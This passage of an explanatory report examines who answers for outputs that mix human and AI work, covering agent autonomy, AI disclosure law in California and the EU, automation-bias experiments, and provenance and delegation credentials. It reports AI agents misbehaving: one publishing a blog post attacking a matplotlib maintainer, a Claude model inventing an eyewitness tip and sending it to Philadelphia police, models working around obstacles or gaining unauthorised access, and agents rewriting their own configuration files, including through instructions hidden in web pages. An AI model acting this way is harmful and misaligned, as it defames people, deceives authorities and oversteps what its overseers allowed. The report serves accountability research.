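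The Index also ranks agents from level 1 to level 5 by how much they do without their users. Its website, the AI Agent Index, places browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where a user has little chance to step in during a task. Company agents are harder to place because staff configure them at level 1 or 2, but once deployed they often run at levels 3 to 5. An event such as an incoming invoice can then start them with nobody involved. A person therefore controls how such an agent is set up, but may not control a particular run.

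### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) judged that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw. Its profile displayed a suspicious number of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which are popular among OpenClaw users.

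The post complained that Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI agent had written it, and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had also searched his past contributions for material and used it to accuse him of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. (The article that the news site Ars Technica withdrew was about this very case, so an AI tool had also invented quotes in the coverage.)

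The account was easy to identify as an AI agent because it barely hid the fact. Knowing this did not help Shambaugh find anyone who could make it stop. The account remained active on GitHub, and at first nobody claimed responsibility for it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, given the agent its own accounts and rotated between several AI models. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

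If the operator's account is true, he set a general aim, the agent chose to attack a critic, and nobody approved the result. But an operator who had suggested the post would have good reason to say the same. A closed request followed by an angry blog post fits both versions. His messages to the agent could show which is true, but he controls the machine where they would be stored. Because he rotated between models, any one model developer might also have only part of the exchange.

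### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip through their website for unsolved murders from a sender who appeared to have information about one of the cases. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, reports that an AI model in automated testing made up the account and sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. It had been told to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, and nobody has suggested that a person wanted the tip.

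People set the aim in the influence operations and scams that developers have exposed. In this case, people at Anthropic set only the exercise, and the model chose the task, wrote the statement and submitted it.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived. They then found it in the website's records. The spam label was correct, but it contained no information about the sender. A malicious caller, a confused witness and a badly designed test could all produce a false tip, and the police would want to respond differently to each.

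Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal. That description fits the Philadelphia tip, largely because the tip landed in the spam folder of a busy website.

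Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip seems to be a different problem, because the model apparently met no obstacle and submitting the form completed the task it had set itself. Training a model to respect restrictions might not prevent this, since a public tip form has no notice telling visitors who are testing web pages to stay away.

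### What outsiders can see and what needs logs

An outsider sees an agent's actions and their timing. Logs can also contain the instructions that came before an action, which are often the only way to tell whether a person asked for it. The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence from outside | Evidence from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Did software carry out the action? | Often good, if the speed or regularity is beyond a person | The program and account that acted |
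| Did a person ask for this action? | Usually weak, because prompts leave no public trace | The message, schedule or event that started the run |
| Who set the general aim? | Good only when the instructions are public, like Moltbook's checklist | The agent's configuration files and their history |
| Did a person approve the action? | Almost none | A record of the approval, if the system asked for one |

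Logs would probably resolve the matplotlib case if they were complete and the operator had not altered them. They are less reliable evidence of approval, because people may click "yes" without reading.

Configuration files can mislead too, because they change. *Autoreflection* points out that an OpenClaw agent can edit the file that describes its own personality. The agent's owner can also edit it, as can an attacker who tricks the agent with instructions hidden in a web page. An investigator who finds the line "never back down from a critic" in such a file can't tell from the line alone who put it there. To find out, the investigator would need earlier versions of the file and a record of who or what made each change.

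Someone also has to search the logs of what agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those because no human team could have read so many. The wider search found no further cases as serious. Because it targeted unauthorised access, even a thorough search of this kind could miss an agent that simply filled in a tip form.

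Companies that use agents may have far fewer records to search. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) quotes the Index's finding that, for many business agents, public information does not make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs. If the agent triggered by the invoice paid the wrong supplier, the company might be unable to tell whether an employee had asked for the payment.

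## Who answers for a hybrid output in law and in practice

If a company's agent pays the wrong supplier, the company still owes the right one, whether an employee or a schedule started the payment. Courts can often decide who owes what without finding out whether a person or a program acted. Some laws on bots and AI-written text, however, impose duties that depend on how much a person did.

### California's bot law

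California's bot law has applied since July 2019. Section 17940 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person".

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a proposed amendment, California law bans using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. The law doesn't ban hybrid accounts, and anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

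The definition gives no figure for "substantially all", and it is unclear what to count. Suppose a person writes 200 posts while software gives 9,800 likes from the same account. Software performed 98% of the actions but wrote none of the posts. ABTL (2019), the publication of a trial lawyers' association, gives the example of a customer-service account that asks a few automated questions before an employee takes over. Such an account might not legally be a bot, although many of its interactions are automated.

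The phrase "the result of a person" is no clearer. The statute counts companies and governments as persons, and somebody sets up every bot, so almost nothing would count as a bot on a literal reading. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with no effect. The court would then have to decide whether directing, composing or approving a post is enough to make the post "the result of a person".

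The table applies the law to some mixed accounts, assuming their posts reach people in California. The answers are interpretations of the law's text, not court rulings.

| Account | Is it a bot? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented nurse opposing a tax bill, with a colleague approving each post | Doubtful | No, unless the tax is on a ballot |
| Lobbying firm's invented teacher, with nobody reading the posts | Probably | No, because bus cuts are neither a sale nor an election |
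| Paid troll pasting in a chatbot's text before an election | Probably not | No |
| Volunteers posting a hidden organiser's AI-written messages before an election | No | No |
| Fitness coach selling courses, with a model writing every reply | Probably | Only if the coach means to deceive customers |
| The same coach, writing a third of the replies | Probably not | No |

An operator can therefore avoid the law by having people do more of the posting, even if the deception stays the same. Other operators avoid it because the law covers only a narrow list of purposes.

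Human involvement also matters under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to the committee's analysis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring all chatbots to disclose themselves would violate that amendment. The committee called this debatable, citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the connection between a system's output and a person's choices. On this view, the nurse's post has a stronger claim to protection than the invented teacher's because a person chose to publish it. A law that regulated both alike would be simpler to enforce but more open to legal challenge.

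### Attempts to change the definition

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have expanded the definition of a bot to include accounts whose posts were substantially all generated by AI, if a reasonable person could take the account for a human. It would also have required users to make their bots disclose that they were bots, whatever the purpose of the conversation. Each violation could have cost $1,000.

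The paid troll's account might have counted as a bot under this definition, since a chatbot wrote the text. But the duty to disclose applied only to people who used a bot to communicate "autonomously", and the committee explained that this would exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The troll reads and pastes every message, so the duty probably would not have applied. The bill did not specify how much oversight was enough for the exemption.

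The bill seems to have failed. The trade association CCIA reports that the bill missed a deadline in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025 and carried over to 2026. It was still with that committee in late August 2026, days before the two-year session ended. A 2026 legal database lists no amendment to the definition in the California Legislature's *California § 17940* (2018) since it was enacted.

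Legislators have instead passed separate laws for particular situations. The California Legislature's *California § 22602* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor also signed AB 1609, which requires businesses with revenue above $500 million to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. If a customer asks for a human agent during business hours, the business must try to connect them within 15 minutes or make an appointment within one business day.

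These laws avoid having to measure how automated an account is overall. When a customer starts with a chatbot and moves to an employee, AB 1609 requires disclosure of the chatbot and access to the employee. Neither law would help with the invented nurse, who is not a companion or a customer-service agent.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the Union's main disclosure rules for AI conversations and AI-generated content. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so older summaries may give outdated deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, except that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output in machine-readable form. Fines can reach €15 million or 3%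 of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If a system talks directly to people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

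In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) applies the rule on conversations to individual messages instead of whole accounts. When a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need disclosure unless a person who is the main party to the conversation has properly reviewed and sent them. The possibility that a person could step in does not remove this requirement.

A fitness coach's followers should therefore be told that a model is answering them while the coach is asleep. If the coach reads, corrects and sends a model's draft the next morning, that message needs no notice under this rule. In the Date Bait scam, the automated receptionist would likewise need a notice, but the human mentor, who pressed victims for money with ChatGPT's help, would not.

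The Commission goes further for agents, saying that providers should design them to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict when its agent will meet a person, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one. An agent designed this way would have told the matplotlib maintainer who its operator was.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. In July the Commission approved only their content. The accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026) postponed formal adoption, and therefore their application, until all language versions were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page now describes them as adopted, but it lists no Romanian version.

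### Whether a rushed approval is enough

Published text is exempt from the labelling duty if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper cannot use it to leave a deepfake video unlabelled.

According to the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check doesn't count, nor does a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content.

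If an employee has to approve 400 AI-written posts about the bus service in an eight-hour day, they have 72 seconds per post, without breaks. That is enough to notice an insult or a missing word, but usually not to find out whether ridership really fell by 12%. A record of 400 approvals would prove that a person was involved, but on the Commission's reading most of those posts would still need labels.

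If an editor carefully reviews and approves an article at five o'clock and a model rewrites two paragraphs at six, the exception no longer applies, because the Commission treats any substantive AI change after approval as new AI text. The published version rarely shows the order of these events.

The invented nurse's post would fail the second condition even if the colleague checked every fact. The Commission expects the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, and the campaign is hiding its involvement. The campaign would have to label the post if it operates in the EU or aims the post at readers there. The label would show that AI wrote the text but not that the nurse is invented.

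Other posts need no label even if they contain AI text, so a missing label does not show that a post is free of it. The deployer's duty does not cover a private person who uses a chatbot in their spare time to write about bus cuts. It probably does not cover an unpaid volunteer who posts a hidden organiser's messages either. The organiser may be a deployer, but the guidelines do not address campaigns that publish through other people's personal accounts.

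The exception is reasonable for a newspaper that has a model summarise a council decision and an editor check the result. If the summary is wrong, readers know whom to complain to. It would be odd to require a warning on that article but not on an unchecked one that a tired reporter wrote alone. But the exception depends on approval, the role for which outsiders usually have the least evidence, and a deployer that wants to avoid a label has a strong incentive to exaggerate the review.

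### How well reviewers catch errors

Experiments suggest that a reviewer may not notice when a model is wrong. The most detailed ones come from medicine and hiring, where researchers can control the model's advice and compare reviewers' decisions with a standard.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. The first group received the advice unchanged. For the second group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

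The 11.6-point difference is an average across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the experiment shows the harm done by bad advice but not whether doctors would do better without any.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were trained to read the images and had the authority to overrule the suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. Very experienced radiologists judged 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

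Reviewers can also pass on a model's bias without sharing it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job applicants with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time. An employer using such a system could truthfully report that a person made every decision.

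This weakens rules that require only some human involvement. California's SB 947, which the governor signed in 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) explains that when an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the result. If the manager who corroborates it sees only the system's score, this step may add little. A manager who reads the employee's work before seeing the score is more likely to notice a mistake.

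Human review is sometimes useful, however. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A local transport reporter may therefore be good at checking a model's article about buses but poor at checking its article about kidney disease.

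None of these experiments tested people approving social media posts, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But the experiments suggest that approval is a real form of control only when the reviewer has relevant knowledge, evidence besides the model's output, enough time, and permission to say no without being punished for the delay.

A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the drafts may be good or the reviewer may not be checking them carefully. A company could find out by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer caught four out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Even this small test would be better evidence than a log of 400 clicks. The company would have to remove the planted drafts before publication.

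### When nobody seems to be responsible

Philosophers have long worried that nobody will deserve blame for what autonomous systems do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. Manufacturers and operators of machines that learn may lack that knowledge and control. It would then be unfair to blame them for the result, and blaming the machine instead would serve no purpose.

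The attack on the matplotlib maintainer seems to fit, if the operator really neither requested nor read the post. The developers of the models he used could not have predicted that a rejected code change would lead to an article about a stranger. The operator and the developers can each point to something another party controlled.

Elish (2019) described nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot, and much of the criticism after the crash fell on them.

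The employee who approves 400 posts a day is in a similar position. If one of the posts defames a bus driver, the firm can point to the employee's name in the log. But the firm chose the model and set a quota that left 72 seconds for each check. Adding an approver to a badly designed process can make it easier to blame someone without making errors less likely.

The two problems can occur in the same case. A court may conclude that neither the developer nor the director could have foreseen a particular post, while the company dismisses the junior employee who clicked "approve".

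One reply to the responsibility gap is that a legal system can hold an identifiable principal answerable without proof that the principal controlled each action. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even when the employer did not order it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information that the airline's chatbot gave him about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

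This reply is convincing on who should pay compensation. The airline put the chatbot on its website, benefited from it and was better able than a passenger to correct it. Holding principals liable also gives them a reason to prevent errors, because they cannot avoid paying by giving a task to software.

Making someone pay doesn't show that they deserve blame, so part of Matthias's problem remains. Prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or carelessness to convict anyone. Even in a criminal case, though, unpredictability is not a complete excuse. A person who gives an agent its own accounts, lets it publish anything and stops reading its output may be careless because they can't predict what it will do.

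The reply also holds only if someone can find the principal. The maintainer could not have sued an anonymous operator, and a court order against a foreign intelligence service would be hard to enforce.

### How platforms assign responsibility

Platforms can hold account owners responsible through their own rules, without a court ruling. GitHub, where the matplotlib dispute began, has for years allowed "machine accounts" for automated tasks. A person must set up the account, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible.

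Wikipedia's English edition is stricter about automation. Operators generally need approval before running a bot, and the bot's page must identify them. The site also has a rule for editing that merely resembles a bot's. An editor who makes rapid edits full of errors that an attentive person would have avoided must slow down or stop, whether they used a bot, used a script or edited by hand.

Wikipedia's rule doesn't require moderators to work out what share of the edits came from software, which is the difficulty with California's definition. The rule works partly because the main harm, a large number of bad edits, is visible on the site. A similar rule would be less useful against the lobbying firm's invented teacher, whose posts may be accurate, polite and infrequent.

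GitHub's rule shows the limits of making an owner responsible for an agent. The rule made the agent's operator answerable from the first day, but opening an account required little more than an email address, and he stayed anonymous. GitHub could have suspended the account, which would have stopped its posts but left the maintainer with no one to complain to. Stricter identity checks would help in such cases, but they would also harm dissidents and others with good reasons to hide their names.

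### Operators, deployers and developers

Several parties may share responsibility for one output. The table shows each party's position under the Commission's guidelines if the lobbying firm runs its invented teacher personas in an EU town.

| Party | Part in the campaign | Position under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Offers the writing tool | Provider, with duties about marking and disclosure |
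| Lobbying firm | Decides to use the tool for the posts | Deployer, must label them |
| Firm's employees and freelancers | Follow the firm's instructions | Not separate deployers |
| Client | Commissions the campaign but takes no decisions about AI | Not a deployer |
| Social network | Distributes the posts | Not a deployer, though other laws apply |

Employees have some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, because the firm can't transfer its labelling duty to the person who clicks "approve". The treatment of clients is less satisfying, because Article 50 doesn't require anyone to name the client, even when the client is the principal. Rules on political advertising or lobbying may require this, but they cover who paid for the text, not whether AI wrote it.

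"Operator" can be confusing here because the Commission uses it for providers and deployers together, while in ordinary use an agent's operator is whoever runs it from day to day. That may be an employee, the deployer, or a hobbyist to whom the deployer's duties don't apply.

It would be sensible to divide duties according to what each party can control. An operator can give clear instructions, watch the agent and stop it. A deployer decides whether to use an agent for a task, how much access it gets and how much time reviewers have. A developer can test a model for dangerous behaviour, limit what it does by default and warn customers about faults they could not discover themselves. If one party failed in its duties, that would not necessarily excuse the others.

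California's case against OpenAI concerns the developer's responsibility. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and its power to act against public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that an attack by its experimental agents in July was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

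Bonta challenges the idea of a responsibility gap. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. The state argues that OpenAI could foresee the general kind of harm and should have guarded against it. It does not need to show that the company could have predicted each step the agents took, much as the owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing whom it would bite.

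The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, but whether its earlier precautions were adequate will depend on what the company knew at the time and what it could reasonably have done.

The case is also simpler than most hybrid ones in one respect, because OpenAI built the models, chose the tests and ran the agents, making it the developer, deployer and operator. A ruling against OpenAI would settle much less about the matplotlib case, where the agent's operator had not built any of the models.

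## Records of origin, and the categories overseers of agents need

The matplotlib maintainer knew that an AI agent had attacked him but could not find out whose it was. Standards bodies, regulators and engineers are working on ways to attach such information to files, accounts and agents' requests. Each scheme certifies something different, and some would have helped him much more than others.

### Signed records for media files

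The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made and changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to apply them to material from generative AI.

Suppose the lobbying firm photographs a full bus and has a model remove most of the passengers. An editing program that follows the standard would take three steps:

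1. It records that it opened an existing photograph and that a model then edited it, with the time and the name of the software.
2. It calculates a hash of the finished image, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It combines these statements into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.

Anyone who receives the image can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, nobody has changed the image since the key holder signed it.

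Each step in the record can have a source type. Four of these matter most for mixed media:

- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* means that a model created the whole item without existing media as its main input.
- *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia* means that a generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the item.
- *compositeSynthetic* means that the item combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI.
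- *humanEdits* means that a person made the changes.

Because the types apply to steps, a record can show that a model created an image at ten o'clock and a designer retouched it at eleven. It could also show that a model made the last change to a newspaper article, after the editor had finished. The program can also mark the affected region, such as a rectangle in a photograph or three paragraphs of a PDF, but this is optional because some tools cannot track regions.

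The categories overlap, however. C2PA's example of the second type is a photograph combined with AI-generated imagery, which also fits the third. Two programs could therefore classify the same edit differently.

The AI disclosure, a newer part of the C2PA standard, has fields for the model and the level of human oversight. C2PA presents it as going well beyond a binary "AI-generated" label. That is fair for recording how content was composed, but less so for recording whether a person approved it. Only the type of model is mandatory, and the example given for the oversight field, "prompt_guided", indicates that a person instructed the model but not that anyone checked the result.

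The signer vouches for all of this, but the signature does not make the statements true. If a program adds an image that has no record of its own, the signer's word may be the only evidence for the source type. An accurate record can also be easy to misread, since the second source type would correctly apply to both the doctored bus and a photograph in which a model had sharpened the number plate.

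Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot of the bus is a new file without the original's history. C2PA lets publishers store a record separately from the file, but someone who copies a paragraph into a post will usually lose both the embedded record and the separate one. The scheme is therefore better suited to photographs and videos than to the short texts that most of the invented accounts publish.

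### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling, which supports Article 50 of the AI Act, relies on the AI company (the provider) and the publisher (the deployer) to disclose different things. Two working groups drafted the *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025). One dealt with how providers mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, and the other with how deployers disclose deepfakes and certain texts to the public.

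Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and the final version came out on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to show they comply with the Act (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

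The duty behind the code covers text that AI has "generated" or "manipulated", according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A publisher could go further and label "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" material separately. That would distinguish an article written by a model from a letter translated by one, but it could make the doctored photograph of the bus look more trustworthy, because most of the image is real and "assisted" sounds harmless. The model changed only a small part of the image, but that part misleads people. Neither label would show who is behind the campaign.

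### Proof that a person exists

A personhood credential is meant to show that a real person holds an online account without revealing who that person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in *Personhood credentials* (2024). *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, describes three parties: the user, the issuer and the service the user wants to join.

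The issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris, and then gives them a credential. The person can then present a website with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows they hold a valid credential without revealing which one or their name.

If each person could get only one credential, and a site accepted each credential once, the lobbying firm would need 40 people to open accounts for its 40 invented teachers. That would be a real obstacle to an operation run by three employees and a script. The limit would do little against Dark Clark, which employed real researchers, or against a hidden organiser who sends AI-written messages to volunteers. A credential holder can also paste in a chatbot's text, rent the account out or let an agent use it.

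Proof of personhood therefore helps with the role of owner but doesn't settle the other four. It may also bring wrongful suspicion on a new group of people, those who lack the right documents or refuse to have their eyes scanned.

### Credentials for agents

For agents, the useful question is whom they act for. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises an earlier proposal by Chan and colleagues that instances of AI systems should carry identifiers linking them to accountable parties. Identifying the instance matters because thousands of people may run agents on the same model. The model's name would not have led the matplotlib maintainer to the operator, but an identifier for that particular agent might have.

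Whoever issues the identifier vouches for the link, which is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. An issuer that asks only for an email address would have given the maintainer little help. Someone who runs free software on their own computer may also be able to omit the identifier.

A delegation credential also records what the agent is allowed to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action it is taking. They compare this to how people already let a calendar app read their appointments.

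A customer might authorise a shopping agent to spend up to £40 on a kettle, at one shop, before Friday. The agent would present a credential stating these limits at the checkout, and the shop would verify it. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, cryptography could ensure that the second had no more authority than the first. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the initial limits. If the model enters £4,000 instead of £40 and the customer clicks "allow", the cryptography will enforce the £4,000 limit.

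Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. An agent limited to £40 per purchase could still spend £3,900 by making a hundred purchases of £39. A system called Bounded Agents therefore tracks an agent's history and budget during a session and rejects prohibited combinations. Another system, VERA, handles the withdrawal of permission from an agent that several people share. If a manager and an accountant have each authorised a payment agent and the manager leaves, VERA can cancel the manager's authorisation without affecting the accountant's.

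Payment companies have adopted a narrower version of the idea. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie it to the contents of the transaction, so permission to buy a kettle does not also cover a television. Such a mandate is better evidence of approval than a general authorisation, though a customer can still approve one without reading it. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one that standardises how agents check out.

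Delegation controls an agent's speech less well than its purchases. A credential can easily include a £40 spending limit, but a rule like "be fair to people who reject your code" is hard to write into one. The matplotlib agent's operator could have given it valid permission to publish on its blog, and the attack would have fallen within that permission.

### Signed requests on the web

Any program can copy another's user-agent string. Web Bot Auth, described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), addresses this by letting automated programs sign the requests they send to websites. The operator publishes a set of public keys at a standard web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and adds a header that tells the site where to find the public keys. The site can then check that the request came from a holder of the private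 key.

A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with the agent's identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. (The IETF is the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards.)

The scheme had influential supporters in 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of websites, and Major works at Google. According to the personal blog post *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare already verifies the signatures, and the IETF's working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) was still a draft in September. Cloudflare's support means many sites could recognise a signed agent, but it does not show how many agents sign their requests.

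Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, but it does not check nonces, the one-time numbers that can stop someone from sending the same request twice. A copied request might therefore work again until its signature expires.

Even a perfect signature would leave much of Amazon's problem unsolved. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out that a verified agent can still do something the site doesn't want. Prosopo sells bot protection, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. A browser company's signature would identify the company, but Amazon would also need a delegation credential to know which customer had sent the agent.

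Signing does help a site trace unwanted visitors. In *Wikipedia traces AI agents, and the web learns to see them*, Linford (2026) reports the Wikimedia Foundation's statement that its wikis were edited by agents it believes OpenAI operated. A valid signature would have given Wikimedia stronger evidence of who operated them. But the agents would have had to sign those edits, and an agent doing something its operator never planned may not use the approved route. A company could reduce this risk by signing all agent traffic as it leaves the company's network, so that signing doesn't depend on the agent.

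### Who signs a mathematics paper

Mathematicians have had to decide in public how to describe work that people and models share, and their answers are incompatible. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, discusses a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog had earlier named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people involved in the final stage.

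The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that one of the discipline's values is that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. The Next Web reports that the declaration asks mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools and not to accept AI systems as authors.

Other researchers sign papers under their own names and credit the model in the text. Scientific American describes two papers on the same result in quantum cryptography, one by a student and the other by a pair of professors, submitted on the same day. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas of the proof.

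The usual argument against listing a model as an author is that it cannot take responsibility. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools from authorship for this reason. Pennock (2026) agrees in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, and argues that scientists must oversee their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work.

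But that argument depends on what authorship is for. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians declined to sign the Declaration because they believed an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The post defends the Declaration's position as a political statement that does not follow from any universal concept of the author. This seems right. A community may reserve bylines for humans, but that decision doesn't establish who had the idea.

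Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defines the author as the person who can answer for a text. He was responding to Denmark's culture minister, who had said that an entrepreneur who used AI while writing his autobiography had not written it himself. Bjerre's definition, which describes what Goffman calls the principal, makes the entrepreneur the author of his book, but it would also make a politician the author of every speech an aide wrote.

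The company byline shows who is responsible for a paper but doesn't show who did what. Listing the model as the author would show where the work came from, but a reader with a complaint could reach someone only through the company. Separate fields for responsibility and origin would record both. Many journals already use CRediT, a list of 14 contributor roles that separates, for example, having the idea from writing the first draft.

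Someone must still be responsible for a paper after a computer has checked its proof, because a proof checker does not look for missing citations. The Declaration warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. If a colleague finds her own lemma in the paper without credit, someone has to correct the paper.

### A record built from the five roles

None of these schemes covers all five roles. The record in the table combines them with the rules and investigations discussed earlier. It adds fields for authority and for links to other accounts, because two outputs with the same roles may differ in both.

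| Field | What it holds | Published ideas it draws on |
|---|---|---|
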